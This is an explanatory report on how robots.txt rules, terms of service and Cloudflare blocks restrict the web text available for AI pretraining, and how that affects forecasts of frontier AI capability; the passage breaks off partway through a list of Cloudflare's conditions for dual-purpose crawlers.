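# How restrictions on web data affect forecasts of frontier AI capability

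## How do AI forecasts depend on the supply of text?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. They gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which developers run trillions of words of existing text through a model and adjust it to make its predictions more accurate. Most of that text comes from the public web, and a growing share of websites now tell AI developers not to collect their text.

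These refusals matter for forecasting because better models have so far needed more text. Governments, companies and safety researchers plan around estimates of when AI systems will reach particular abilities, and many of those estimates are based on the assumption that enough text will be available. If websites withdraw enough of it, AI systems could reach some of these abilities later than forecast.

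### From web page to training data

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves copies. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of over 250 billion pages. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes Common Crawl as the basis of most open web datasets. Raw pages make poor training material because they contain menus, advertisements and spam, and the same article may appear on dozens of sites.

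Few leading companies publish what they do next, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on the model family of that name, gives the document count at each step. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots running to the end of 2024. After extracting the readable text, it filtered out spam, adult content, pages of unsuitable length and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. The last step removed repeated passages, such as page footers, and left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the starting number.

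Classifiers then sorted these documents by topic and quality. Software splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes and predicts. One token is about 0.8 of an English word. The web pool came to roughly 8 trillion tokens. The final pretraining mix contained 5.93 trillion, of which 76% were web text and most of the rest were academic papers and computer code.

The recipe has changed little since. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. The paper reports the same extraction, cleaning and removal of duplicates for Common Crawl pages up to October 2025. The training data also includes code, PDF documents and synthetic data (text that a model has written or rewritten).

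When websites restrict access, developers lose only the text that would have survived their filters, so the number of such websites is a poor guide to the loss. Developers lose nothing when a million spam pages are blocked, but they may lose more from one blocked newspaper archive than its page count suggests.

### Two ways for a website to refuse

The commonest technical form of refusal is robots.txt, a plain file at a fixed address on a website. It can be as short as this:

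```
User-agent: AI2Bot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/press/
```

The top line names the Allen Institute's crawler. The "Disallow" line marks the site's archive folder as off limits to that crawler, and the "Allow" line makes an exception for the press releases inside the folder. Compliance is voluntary because the file doesn't block downloads. The institute used this crawler to gather the academic PDFs for *Olmo 3* and reports that it followed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. However, the web pages for *Olmo 3* came through Common Crawl, whose crawler has a different name, so these three lines would not have affected their collection.

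Terms of service are the conditions a site's owner sets for using the site. They can include rules that robots.txt has no standard way to express, such as allowing search engines to copy an article but forbidding anyone to train a model on it. Because they are written as legal prose for people and companies, a crawler has no simple way to interpret them. Contract law determines whether they bind a visitor who never clicked "agree". A site's terms may also contradict its robots.txt file, for example by forbidding AI training when the file admits every crawler. A restriction in either place counts as an opt-out, meaning any statement by a site or rights holder that its content may not be used to train AI.

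### Why more compute calls for more text

Forecasters usually start from compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. Such a formula is a scaling law:

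L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error even a perfect model would make, because no one can fully predict what a writer will say next. A/N^a is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error due to its limited training text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively, but each doubling reduces the error less than the one before.

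The constants are estimated from experiments, and the first published estimates were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The correction matters for data forecasts because the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, in line with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used.

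The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant as compute grows, because a and b are nearly equal. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a calibration against real training runs, not an exact consequence of the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this rule directly by building a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

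The amount of text that a training run calls for follows in three steps:

1. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so total compute is C = 6ND.
2. At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20.
3. Putting that into the first equation gives C = 6D²/20, and so D = √(20C/6).

For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, 20C/6 is 3.33 × 10^26, and its square root is 1.83 × 10^13. The run therefore needs about 18 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion English words, for a model of about 900 billion parameters. Because demand for text grows with the square root of compute, a hundred times the compute requires only ten times the text.

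Moderate departures from the optimal balance of model size and text raise the predicted loss only slightly. Suppose the developer in this example can find only 9 trillion tokens and puts the same compute into a model twice as large. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the predicted loss rises from 1.880 to 1.881, about the same setback as losing a tenth of the compute, but the larger model costs roughly twice as much to run. This calculation extends the formula far beyond the sizes at which anyone has fitted it, but it suggests that a moderate shortage of text raises costs well before it stops progress.

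In practice, developers mostly train on more text than the rule of 20 recommends. The rule minimises the cost of training but ignores the cost of serving the model to users afterwards, so a company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more text, a practice known as overtraining. *Training tokens per parameter*, a table compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 39 for the much larger Llama 3.1-405B. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and reports that the median for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters is now 1,040.

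Many recent models are "mixture-of-experts" models rather than dense ones, which means they use only some of their parameters to process each token. Their ratio of training tokens to parameters therefore depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, are 15.5 tokens per total parameter and 484 per active parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, among models anyone can download, the number of tokens per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

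Overtraining raises the demand for text, though by less than these ratios suggest. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a run at five times the optimal ratio needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text if compute stays constant. The example run of 10^26 FLOP would then need 41 trillion tokens. They also observe that models near the frontier tend to be less overtrained, because the extra training is expensive at that scale. A developer who runs short of text can move back towards 20 tokens per parameter, but the resulting model will be larger and cost more to run.

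### What forecasters do with compute, algorithms and data

A typical forecast multiplies several trends together. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, investment and the price of hardware determine how many FLOP a training run can use in a given year. An estimate of algorithmic progress converts these into "effective FLOP", the compute that the same performance would have required with older methods. The model compares effective FLOP with an estimate of how much a transformative system needs to calculate the probability of such a system for each year, and it has no separate input for data.

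Other forecasters extrapolate test results but keep effective compute as the driver. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends the trend in "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its developers say they do not model data and implicitly assume that it advances in proportion to algorithms. After running the model, one of them manually moved their own median date for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of possible data bottlenecks and partly to allow for unknown errors in the model. The group has since moved its forecasts sharply earlier, so these dates are outdated. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) simplifies further and treats the compute available for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress.

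Forecasters have reasons to leave data out. Compute has grown steadily for over a decade, and analysts can estimate it from chips, power and spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, also argues that public text and other media would suffice for at least a few more years of growth, and that developers increasingly use compute to generate training data for reasoning. The study accepts that finding enough data may be difficult but concludes that the difficulty can be overcome.

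Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. Because the text needed grows with the square root of compute, they would need about 32 times the text. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* projected that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, with electric power as the first limit and chip production as the second. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 800 trillion tokens, more than the 510 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the entire indexed web. Its developers would have to repeat text, use other media or synthetic data, or train a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter.

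*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) points out that the classical scaling law assumes fresh text is freely available, while compute is now growing faster than the supply of good data. Forecasts that rely on this law therefore assume that data keeps up with compute, and don't account for a shortage.

### From a refusal to a later date

For an opt-out to delay a forecast, six things have to happen:

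1. A website states a refusal, and the site holds text that developers would have used.
2. Developers obey. Their own crawlers stay away, and they do not get the same text from an older archive, a reseller or another site's copy.
3. The stock of usable text shrinks enough to matter. A developer who needs 18 trillion tokens and can still choose from 100 trillion has lost variety, perhaps, but not quantity.
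4. Models trained on what remains perform worse at the tasks that the forecast is about. A model may know less about last year's news and write software just as well.
5. Substitutes fall short. Repeated text, licensed archives and synthetic data do not make up the loss at a price developers will pay.
6. The remaining loss moves the date, because developers cannot cover it with more compute or better algorithms.

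Restrictions affect a forecast through a series of steps. If any step fails, even partly, the effect is weaker, and partial failures multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that opt-outs cover a quarter of all useful tokens and that developers honour half of them. The supply then falls by an eighth. If substitutes replace half of the lost text, the shortfall is a sixteenth, and a forecaster who had assumed a loss of a quarter would have overstated it fourfold.

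## How much of the web now refuses AI crawlers?

Published estimates of how much of the web refuses AI crawlers range from under 1% to over 60%. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found an opt-out on 0.70% of German websites. *State of Web Access 2026*, a survey by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, found that 64% of newspaper sites ban at least one AI crawler by name. Both figures can be right because the surveys counted different things. Forecasters need to know how much text is closed, which neither figure measures.

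### Why the published figures differ

The simplest method is to measure the share of websites that refuse AI crawlers, counting large and small sites equally. This share is low across the whole web because most sites are small and use a robots.txt file that their owners didn't write. It is higher among popular sites and highest among news sites.

A count of tokens better reflects what a developer loses. Researchers take an existing training dataset, look up the current rules of each site that supplied text, and calculate the share of tokens that are restricted, meaning they come from sites with an opt-out. Some researchers report this share for a whole dataset, and others only for the sites that supply the most text, where it is several times higher.

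Researchers also define refusal differently. Some count a site only if it bans one particular crawler from every page, usually GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training text. Others count a site that bans at least one crawler on a long list. A few count every robots.txt file that mentions an AI crawler, even if the file allows it. Percentages also rise when researchers leave out sites with no robots.txt file, or count sites that ban all crawlers, including those used by search engines.

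Estimates of how many sites block AI crawlers can double depending on which sites and rules are counted. In 2026, HasData and Thunderbit, two companies that sell scraping tools, each checked the top 10,000 sites on Tranco, a ranking of popular websites that researchers often use. HasData found that 10.3% blocked at least one AI crawler, and Thunderbit found 20.3%. Thunderbit's percentage covers only the 7,248 sites whose robots.txt files it could read, and only 17.0% of those sites had a rule written specifically for AI. Counting just those rules and dividing by all 10,000 sites would lower Thunderbit's figure to about 12%.

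### The baseline of April 2024

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of restricted tokens. The researchers audited about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets derived from Common Crawl. They used two samples. One combined the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each dataset, which came to about 3,950 after removing overlaps. The other was 10,000 domains drawn at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three datasets. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to find monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

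Restrictions rose quickly in the year to April 2024. Across the whole datasets, the share of restricted tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. In the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%. The rise began just after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023 and Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that sites can list in robots.txt to refuse AI training while staying in Google's search results. News sites changed most, with nearly 45% of the news tokens in the largest sources off limits by April 2024, compared with 3% a year earlier.

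The restricted share is 20–33% for the largest sources but 5–7% for all web text, because the text is spread across so many sites. Among the top 2,000 domains, 26.5% had a restrictive robots.txt file, against 3.4% of random domains. If sites outside the top group also restrict about 3.4% of their tokens, the totals that Longpre and colleagues report imply that the largest sources hold only 5% to 20% of all tokens. A forecaster who applied the figure for the largest sources to the whole supply of text would overstate the loss by a factor of four or five. The largest sources may still matter more than their token count suggests, because half of them are news sites or periodicals and many of the rest are encyclopaedias, forums and academic sites.

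The study counts a domain as restricted if it fully bans a crawler from any one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. This overstates what most single developers lose. A developer who relied on OpenAI's crawler would have lost 25.9% of the tokens in C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for one who relied on Common Crawl and 4.1% for one who relied on Meta's crawler. But the definition excludes partial bans, so a newspaper that closed its archive but left its front page open does not count.

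Some developers apply the broad rule. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a language model built to comply with opt-outs, describes removing a site's content if the site had blocked any AI crawler on a list. The developers also removed text that Common Crawl had collected years before the block. English lost more tokens than the other languages.

Some websites try to refuse AI crawlers but block the wrong names. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, 4.5% of websites banned "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but did not ban ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic documents. Website owners have to list each crawler by name and keep the list up to date, and many know only the most famous ones.

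The figure is much larger for terms of service. By April 2024, sites whose terms ruled out crawling or AI use held about 45% of C4's tokens. The margin of error is 15 percentage points either way for C4 and 30 for RefinedWeb. Many of these clauses forbid automated collection in general, and clauses about generative AI became common only in 2024. Longpre and colleagues add that most crawlers ignore such terms. The 45% therefore measures how much text comes with some written objection, and a forecaster shouldn't treat it as lost supply.

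Lawenda's count is much lower, which shows how much the definition matters. He looked only for terms that refuse text mining or AI training. From a sample of 8,000 sites in each of five countries, he estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of reachable sites have such terms. His figure is also lower because he counted sites, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted tokens.

### Which sites refuse

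*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most visited websites, which account for 95% of page loads in Chrome. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of them fully blocked GPTBot. The share rose with popularity, to 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 25.2% of the top thousand. Of the million sites, 4.0% also blocked Google's search crawler, so some were not reacting to AI in particular.

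*AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found a similar pattern in a separate collection of robots.txt files from July 2025. Almost 21% of the top thousand sites had a rule for GPTBot, and such rules were more common on more popular sites.

Blocking varies with a site's subject as well as its popularity. More than 14% of news and entertainment sites in the study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti blocked GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites. Among 3,668 news outlets, 55.4% of those that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check scores as highly factual blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with a low score.

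*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) examined 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one. Archived files show that the share of reputable sites with a ban rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites with one stayed below 10%.

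Both studies took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so they do not independently confirm which outlets are reliable. Reputable sites also tend to be more popular, and popular sites block AI crawlers more. Lawenda, who reviewed the comparison, notes that popularity alone does not explain the gap.

If developers obey these bans, their datasets should gradually lose reliable news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this in FineWeb, a large public dataset of cleaned English pages from Common Crawl. The share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell by over two fifths, from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. But the share was already very small in 2020, and the fall is hard to attribute to opt-outs because sites only began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers three years into that period.

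Average quality did not fall. The two researchers scored samples of FineWeb with the classifier its makers use to select educational text. On average, 8.3% of tokens passed the threshold in releases before 2022, and 9.7% have passed in releases since then. The classifier tests whether a passage would be useful for teaching, so it would not detect a loss of recent reporting. Still, the scores don't support the idea that opt-outs have left developers with mostly poor text.

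The same study estimated a larger share of restricted tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset that the classifier selects. Over 20% of the tokens that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from pages that its crawler was barred from by August 2025. The sample included only pages on the million most visited domains, and popular sites block more often, so the share across all of FineWeb-Edu is probably lower.

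### Counts from 2026

Lawenda's study is the largest recent count that gives a refusal rate. In October 2026, he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on recent lists from Common Crawl and reached 3,445,751 sites. He counted a site as opting out if it had a file banning a known AI crawler from the whole site or used a newer signal that refuses training directly. The share of sites opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. His software's classifications matched separate labels on 299 of 300 sites.

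Popular sites, meaning those on the Tranco list, opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% opted out.

Many site owners never made the decision themselves. In August or September 2026, the e-commerce platform Shoptet began adding this line to the robots.txt files of its customers' shops unless they chose otherwise:

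```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The line lets search engines use the page but prohibits AI training. It accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84%. Across the five countries, defaults set by platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of opt-outs. Where owners had to switch on an opt-out, at most 2.1% did.

Decisions like Shoptet's make the trend hard to extrapolate, since one company can change a national figure within weeks. They could also block crawlers from a lot of text. Longpre and colleagues estimate that shopping sites supplied about 20% of C4's tokens, more than news sites did, though the margin of error is almost 18 points. However, little of the text on a typical product page would pass a filter for educational text.

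Common Crawl's lists undercount the sites that refuse AI crawlers. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that has banned it rarely appears in later lists. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the full Slovak registry. Of the 7,787 he could reach, 4.30% had opted out, compared with 2.94% of domains on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. A developer who checks a new Common Crawl release for restricted sites will also find few, because much of the blocked text never entered it. Longpre and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using datasets collected before the wave of bans.

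The best recent count for news is *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, which covers about 500 publishers and comes from IPTC, the trade body that sets the news industry's technical standards. It includes publishers that blocked IPTC's own crawler, since leaving them out would remove the sites most likely to refuse. CCBot was the most widely blocked crawler, at 41.3%, followed by ByteDance's at 38.5% and GPTBot at 38.1%. Of the publishers, 50.9% blocked no AI crawler, while 24.2% blocked more than twenty. Most publishers that block any AI crawlers therefore block many, so having an obscure crawler helps a developer less than the 2024 figures suggested.

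The remaining surveys cover sites ranging from ordinary websites to newspapers. In *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, specification.website takes its figure from the HTTP Archive, which regularly tests a large sample of websites.

| Survey | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Opt-out from AI training | 0.70–3.82% |
| Lawenda | 7,787 random Slovak sites | Opt-out from AI training | 4.30% |
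| specification.website | 668,523 sites | Any rule for an AI crawler, including permission | 13.1% |
| Zyte | 11,100 landing pages | Any mention of an AI crawler | 13.7% |
| HasData | Top 10,000 sites | Ban on any AI crawler | 10.3% |
| Thunderbit | 7,248 of the top 10,000 sites | Ban on any AI crawler | 20.3% |
| IPTC | About 500 news publishers | Ban on any of 63 crawlers | 49.1% |
| HasData | News publishers | Ban on any AI crawler | 56.4% |
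| Zyte | Newspapers | Ban on any AI crawler by name | 64% |

Counting the sites that mention an AI crawler in their robots.txt files overstates how many ban it, because some sites name a crawler to let it in. TechnologyChecker, a company that tracks the software websites use, examined 4,242 robots.txt files from September 2026 and found 1.6 rules against GPTBot for every rule allowing it.

### Did restrictions grow as forecast?

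Longpre and colleagues projected their figures one year ahead with a statistical model that extends past trends and seasonal patterns. They expected the share of restricted tokens to rise by 2–4 percentage points across the whole datasets by April 2025, and by 7–11 points in the largest sources. Adding these increases to the April 2024 levels gives roughly 7–11% for the whole datasets and 27–44% for the largest sources.

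The nearest later measurement comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), which trained models with and without restricted text. It reports that removing sites that had opted out cut FineWeb-Edu's tokens by 8%. The sites that lost the most documents covered news, science and technology, and health.

The result fits the forecast but is a weak test of it. FineWeb-Edu contains only educational text, whereas the forecast was for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which also contain shops, blogs and company pages. Nobody measured FineWeb-Edu by the same rule in April 2024, so the growth rate of its restricted share is unknown. The 2024 estimate for RefinedWeb was also imprecise, at 6.6% give or take 2.3 points, so a reading of 8% would have been unsurprising even if no more sites had opted out. A proper test would recheck the original 14,000 domains.

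Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a figure of over 20% in the same dataset, but they checked only popular domains, and only for bans on Common Crawl. Both measurements can therefore be correct without a sudden rise between them, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that restrictions grew much faster than forecast.

Other evidence suggests that refusals kept spreading. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025) reports that 4.5% of robots.txt files for desktop sites named GPTBot in 2025, up from 2.9% a year earlier, and mentions of ClaudeBot nearly doubled to 3.6%. These figures count sites, including some that name a crawler to allow it, so they cannot be converted into tokens. For a whole dataset, 8% is a reasonable starting figure for 2025. The figure for late 2026 is probably higher, but there is little evidence of how much.

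### Why sites block, and why many do not

For two decades, websites let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent visitors in return. AI companies send far fewer. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for a large number of websites, measured the exchange for June 2025. For each company, it took the number of web pages that the company's crawlers requested and divided it by the number of visits that arrived through a link from the company's services:

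| Company | Pages crawled per visit sent back |
|---|---|
| Google | about 14 |
| OpenAI | 1,700 |
| Anthropic | 73,000 |

The ratios for AI companies are probably too high, because visits from a phone app often carry no record of where they came from. But Anthropic's recorded visits would have to be about 5,000 times higher for its ratio to match Google's. A publisher that earns money from advertising gets almost nothing back for the pages these companies crawl, and a chatbot may answer readers' questions with the publisher's own reporting.

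Site owners distinguish between kinds of crawler. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), drawing on Cloudflare's data, reports that between July 2025 and January 2026 nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. Owners are also more tolerant of crawlers that fetch a page to answer a user's question, since the answer may include a link. In the study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 6.5% of sites blocked the crawler ChatGPT uses for this, while 10.6% blocked GPTBot.

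Some sites still allow AI crawlers because they fear losing readers. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, cites Cloudflare as saying that small sites must choose between accepting AI training and becoming harder to find. Because robots.txt addresses crawlers by name, an owner has to know which of them serve search and which collect training text. For example, Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI, and a site that wants to refuse only the training must know to list Google-Extended separately.

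There is some evidence that blocking AI crawlers reduces visits to publishers' sites. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large newspaper sites, about three quarters of which began blocking AI crawlers at various times from mid-2023. They compared the change in visits after each newspaper's block with the change over the same weeks at newspapers that had not blocked crawlers by then. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of a block. The traffic data may have included some bots, so Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis with browsing records from a panel of American households. The fall was again about 7%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. When they added smaller publishers, the estimates were also negative and imprecise.

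Zhao and Berman suggest that newspapers that blocked AI crawlers lost readers mainly because chatbots mentioned them less often. But blocking a training crawler cannot remove a newspaper from a model that has already finished training, so a fall in readership within six weeks would have to come from blocking crawlers that fetch pages for live answers, or from something else that happened at those newspapers around the same time. The data also stop before May 2024, when Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results, and the effect of blocking on readership may have changed since.

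Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024, which suggests they took the risk seriously. Others block only some AI companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while banning those of its competitors, which they attribute to licensing agreements. A count that treats a site as closed if it bans any AI crawler would include all three newspapers, although OpenAI can still collect their text.

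## Does refusing a crawler keep text out of training?

An opt-out keeps some text out of training, but less than the counts of opt-outs suggest. It usually stops a well-known crawler from collecting new pages if the site's owner has named that crawler. It does not remove copies that developers already hold or cover copies on other websites.

### How a refused article can still reach a training set

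Suppose a regional newspaper published an investigation into a water company in March 2022. In January 2025 the newspaper's owner edited robots.txt to ban GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot from the whole site.

A crawler can simply ignore the file, and some crawlers present themselves as ordinary browsers.

A crawler can also obey the file and find no rule that applies to it. A crawler launched in 2026 will not be on a list written in January 2025. The site owner could ban every crawler with a wildcard, but would then have to readmit each search engine by name to stay in its results.

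Older copies are probably the largest gap in the protection a crawler ban gives. If Common Crawl saved the article in April 2022, that copy normally stays in its public archive. The Allen Institute built *Olmo 3* from snapshots running to the end of 2024, so a ban in January 2025 would have come too late for all of them. A developer would exclude the article only if it checked the newspaper's current rules and deleted the old copies they forbid, as *Apertus*'s developers did. Companies that have run their own crawlers for years also hold private archives, whose contents outsiders cannot check.

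A newspaper's robots.txt file covers only the newspaper's own site. If a partner paper reprints an article, or a reader pastes it into a forum, crawlers can collect it there. Removing duplicates from the training data does not keep the article out, because developers usually keep one copy, and if the original is missing, they keep a reprint.

The newspaper can't ban Googlebot without leaving Google's search results. Its owner could have refused training by listing Google-Extended, which doesn't affect a site's inclusion or ranking in search, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. But the owner listed only three other crawlers, so Google may train on the investigation even though the owner meant to refuse.

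Finally, a chatbot may fetch the article to answer a user's question about the water company. OpenAI says it does not train directly on pages fetched this way (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Somesite I Used To Crawl*). The text could still enter training if a company trains on its users' conversations.

### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt on websites the researchers controlled. They compiled 24 names associated with AI, three of which, including Google-Extended, are only labels for use in robots.txt and have no crawler of their own. Eight of the other 21 visited the test sites in a way that showed whether they obeyed, and seven did. Those seven included the main crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. Bytespider, run by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did not obey.

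A larger study had less reassuring results. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed 40 days of server logs from 36 websites at their university, covering about 3.9 million requests from 130 bots that identified themselves and many that did not. The researchers installed three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, for two weeks each, and compared how each bot behaved under each version. On the other sites, they left the rules unchanged and recorded how often bots requested the file.

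Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, such as a ban on certain pages, than milder ones. Crawlers that collect data for search marketing obeyed most, and search engine crawlers were among those that obeyed least. AI assistants and crawlers that gather AI training data fell in between. Crawlers for AI search engines rarely requested robots.txt.

These results conflict with the tests by Liu and colleagues less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues averaged over many kinds of bot, most of which do not supply frontier developers. GPTBot accounted for 1,225 of roughly 762,000 visits in their logs, and ClaudeBot for 684, so the study offers limited evidence about frontier developers' crawlers. Some apparent violations also came from bots falsely using a reputable crawler's name. And because the rules changed every two weeks, a bot that seldom rechecked robots.txt could appear to ignore rules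 it had not yet read.

Neither study can show what developers train on, because both measured only whether a crawler fetched a page.

Companies also change their policies. ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, obeyed robots.txt in tests by Liu and colleagues. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed its promise that the crawler would comply from the crawler's description, reasoning that fetching a page at a user's request is not automated crawling. In February 2026, however, Anthropic committed to having all three of its crawlers obey robots.txt.

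The same article cites TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access. TollBit found in August 2026 that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. This figure is not a reliable estimate of how much disallowed text ends up in training, because page fetchers mostly serve live answers.

Many people who object to training never opt out. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once the researchers explained it, although most did not trust AI companies to obey it. Artists also often cannot edit the file, since some hosting services do not let them. Opt-outs could therefore rise without any change in opinion if platforms make refusing easier.

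### How a network block differs from a request

Cloudflare can enforce a refusal because a crawler's request for a page reaches Cloudflare's servers before the website's. Cloudflare tries to identify the crawler from the name it gives, its network address and its behaviour. If the site's owner has chosen to block that kind of crawler, Cloudflare returns an error instead of the page.

*Robotcop*, by Martinho, Allen and Duarte, describes a Cloudflare tool that shows site owners which AI services are ignoring their robots.txt files and lets them turn the same rules into blocks. A block can also catch crawlers the owner has never heard of. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Block AI Bots*, the settings cover known crawlers and unverified bots in the same category.

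A site can still block only the crawlers it recognises. In 2025, Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots after documenting undeclared crawlers disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity denied training AI models. Liu and colleagues tested network blocks and found that they protect sites better than robots.txt does, but the lists of AI crawlers were incomplete, and the blocks could not stop training by Google or Meta. A network block also has no effect on old copies or reprints.

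Surveys of robots.txt can miss these blocks, because an owner can block a crawler without listing it there. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training. Cloudflare serves more than 20% of web domains, so these blocks cover at least 3.4% of web domains. Many of these sites probably also refuse crawlers in robots.txt, so adding this figure to the survey results would count them twice.

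### What Cloudflare changed between July 2025 and September 2026

Cloudflare began offering a one-click block on AI crawlers in July 2024, The Decoder reports. In July 2025 it made blocking the default for new domains, while asking each owner whether to let AI crawlers in. It also began offering to manage customers' robots.txt files, and by September 2025 more than 3.8 million domains used that service to refuse training, according to Cloudflare (2025).

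On 1 July 2026 the company replaced its single category of AI bots with three. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) defines them by what a crawler does. Search crawlers build an index to answer later questions. Agents act for a person in real time, for example by fetching a page for a chatbot's user. Training crawlers collect text to build or adjust a model. One crawler can belong to several categories.

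Lee and Becker also announced new defaults for 15 September. Cloudflare would block training crawlers and agents on pages with ads, reasoning that an owner who shows ads wants human visitors. The plan covered new domains and, Search Engine Journal reported, existing free customers who had not changed their settings. Cloudflare would also apply the strictest relevant rule to crawlers with several purposes. Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot would then lose access to every site that had chosen to block training, and those sites would risk disappearing from search results.

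Cloudflare withdrew the second part of that plan before it took effect. In August, Lee, in *Say it once*, set four conditions under which a crawler used for both search and training could keep its access:

- It must respect a refusal of training in robots.txt.
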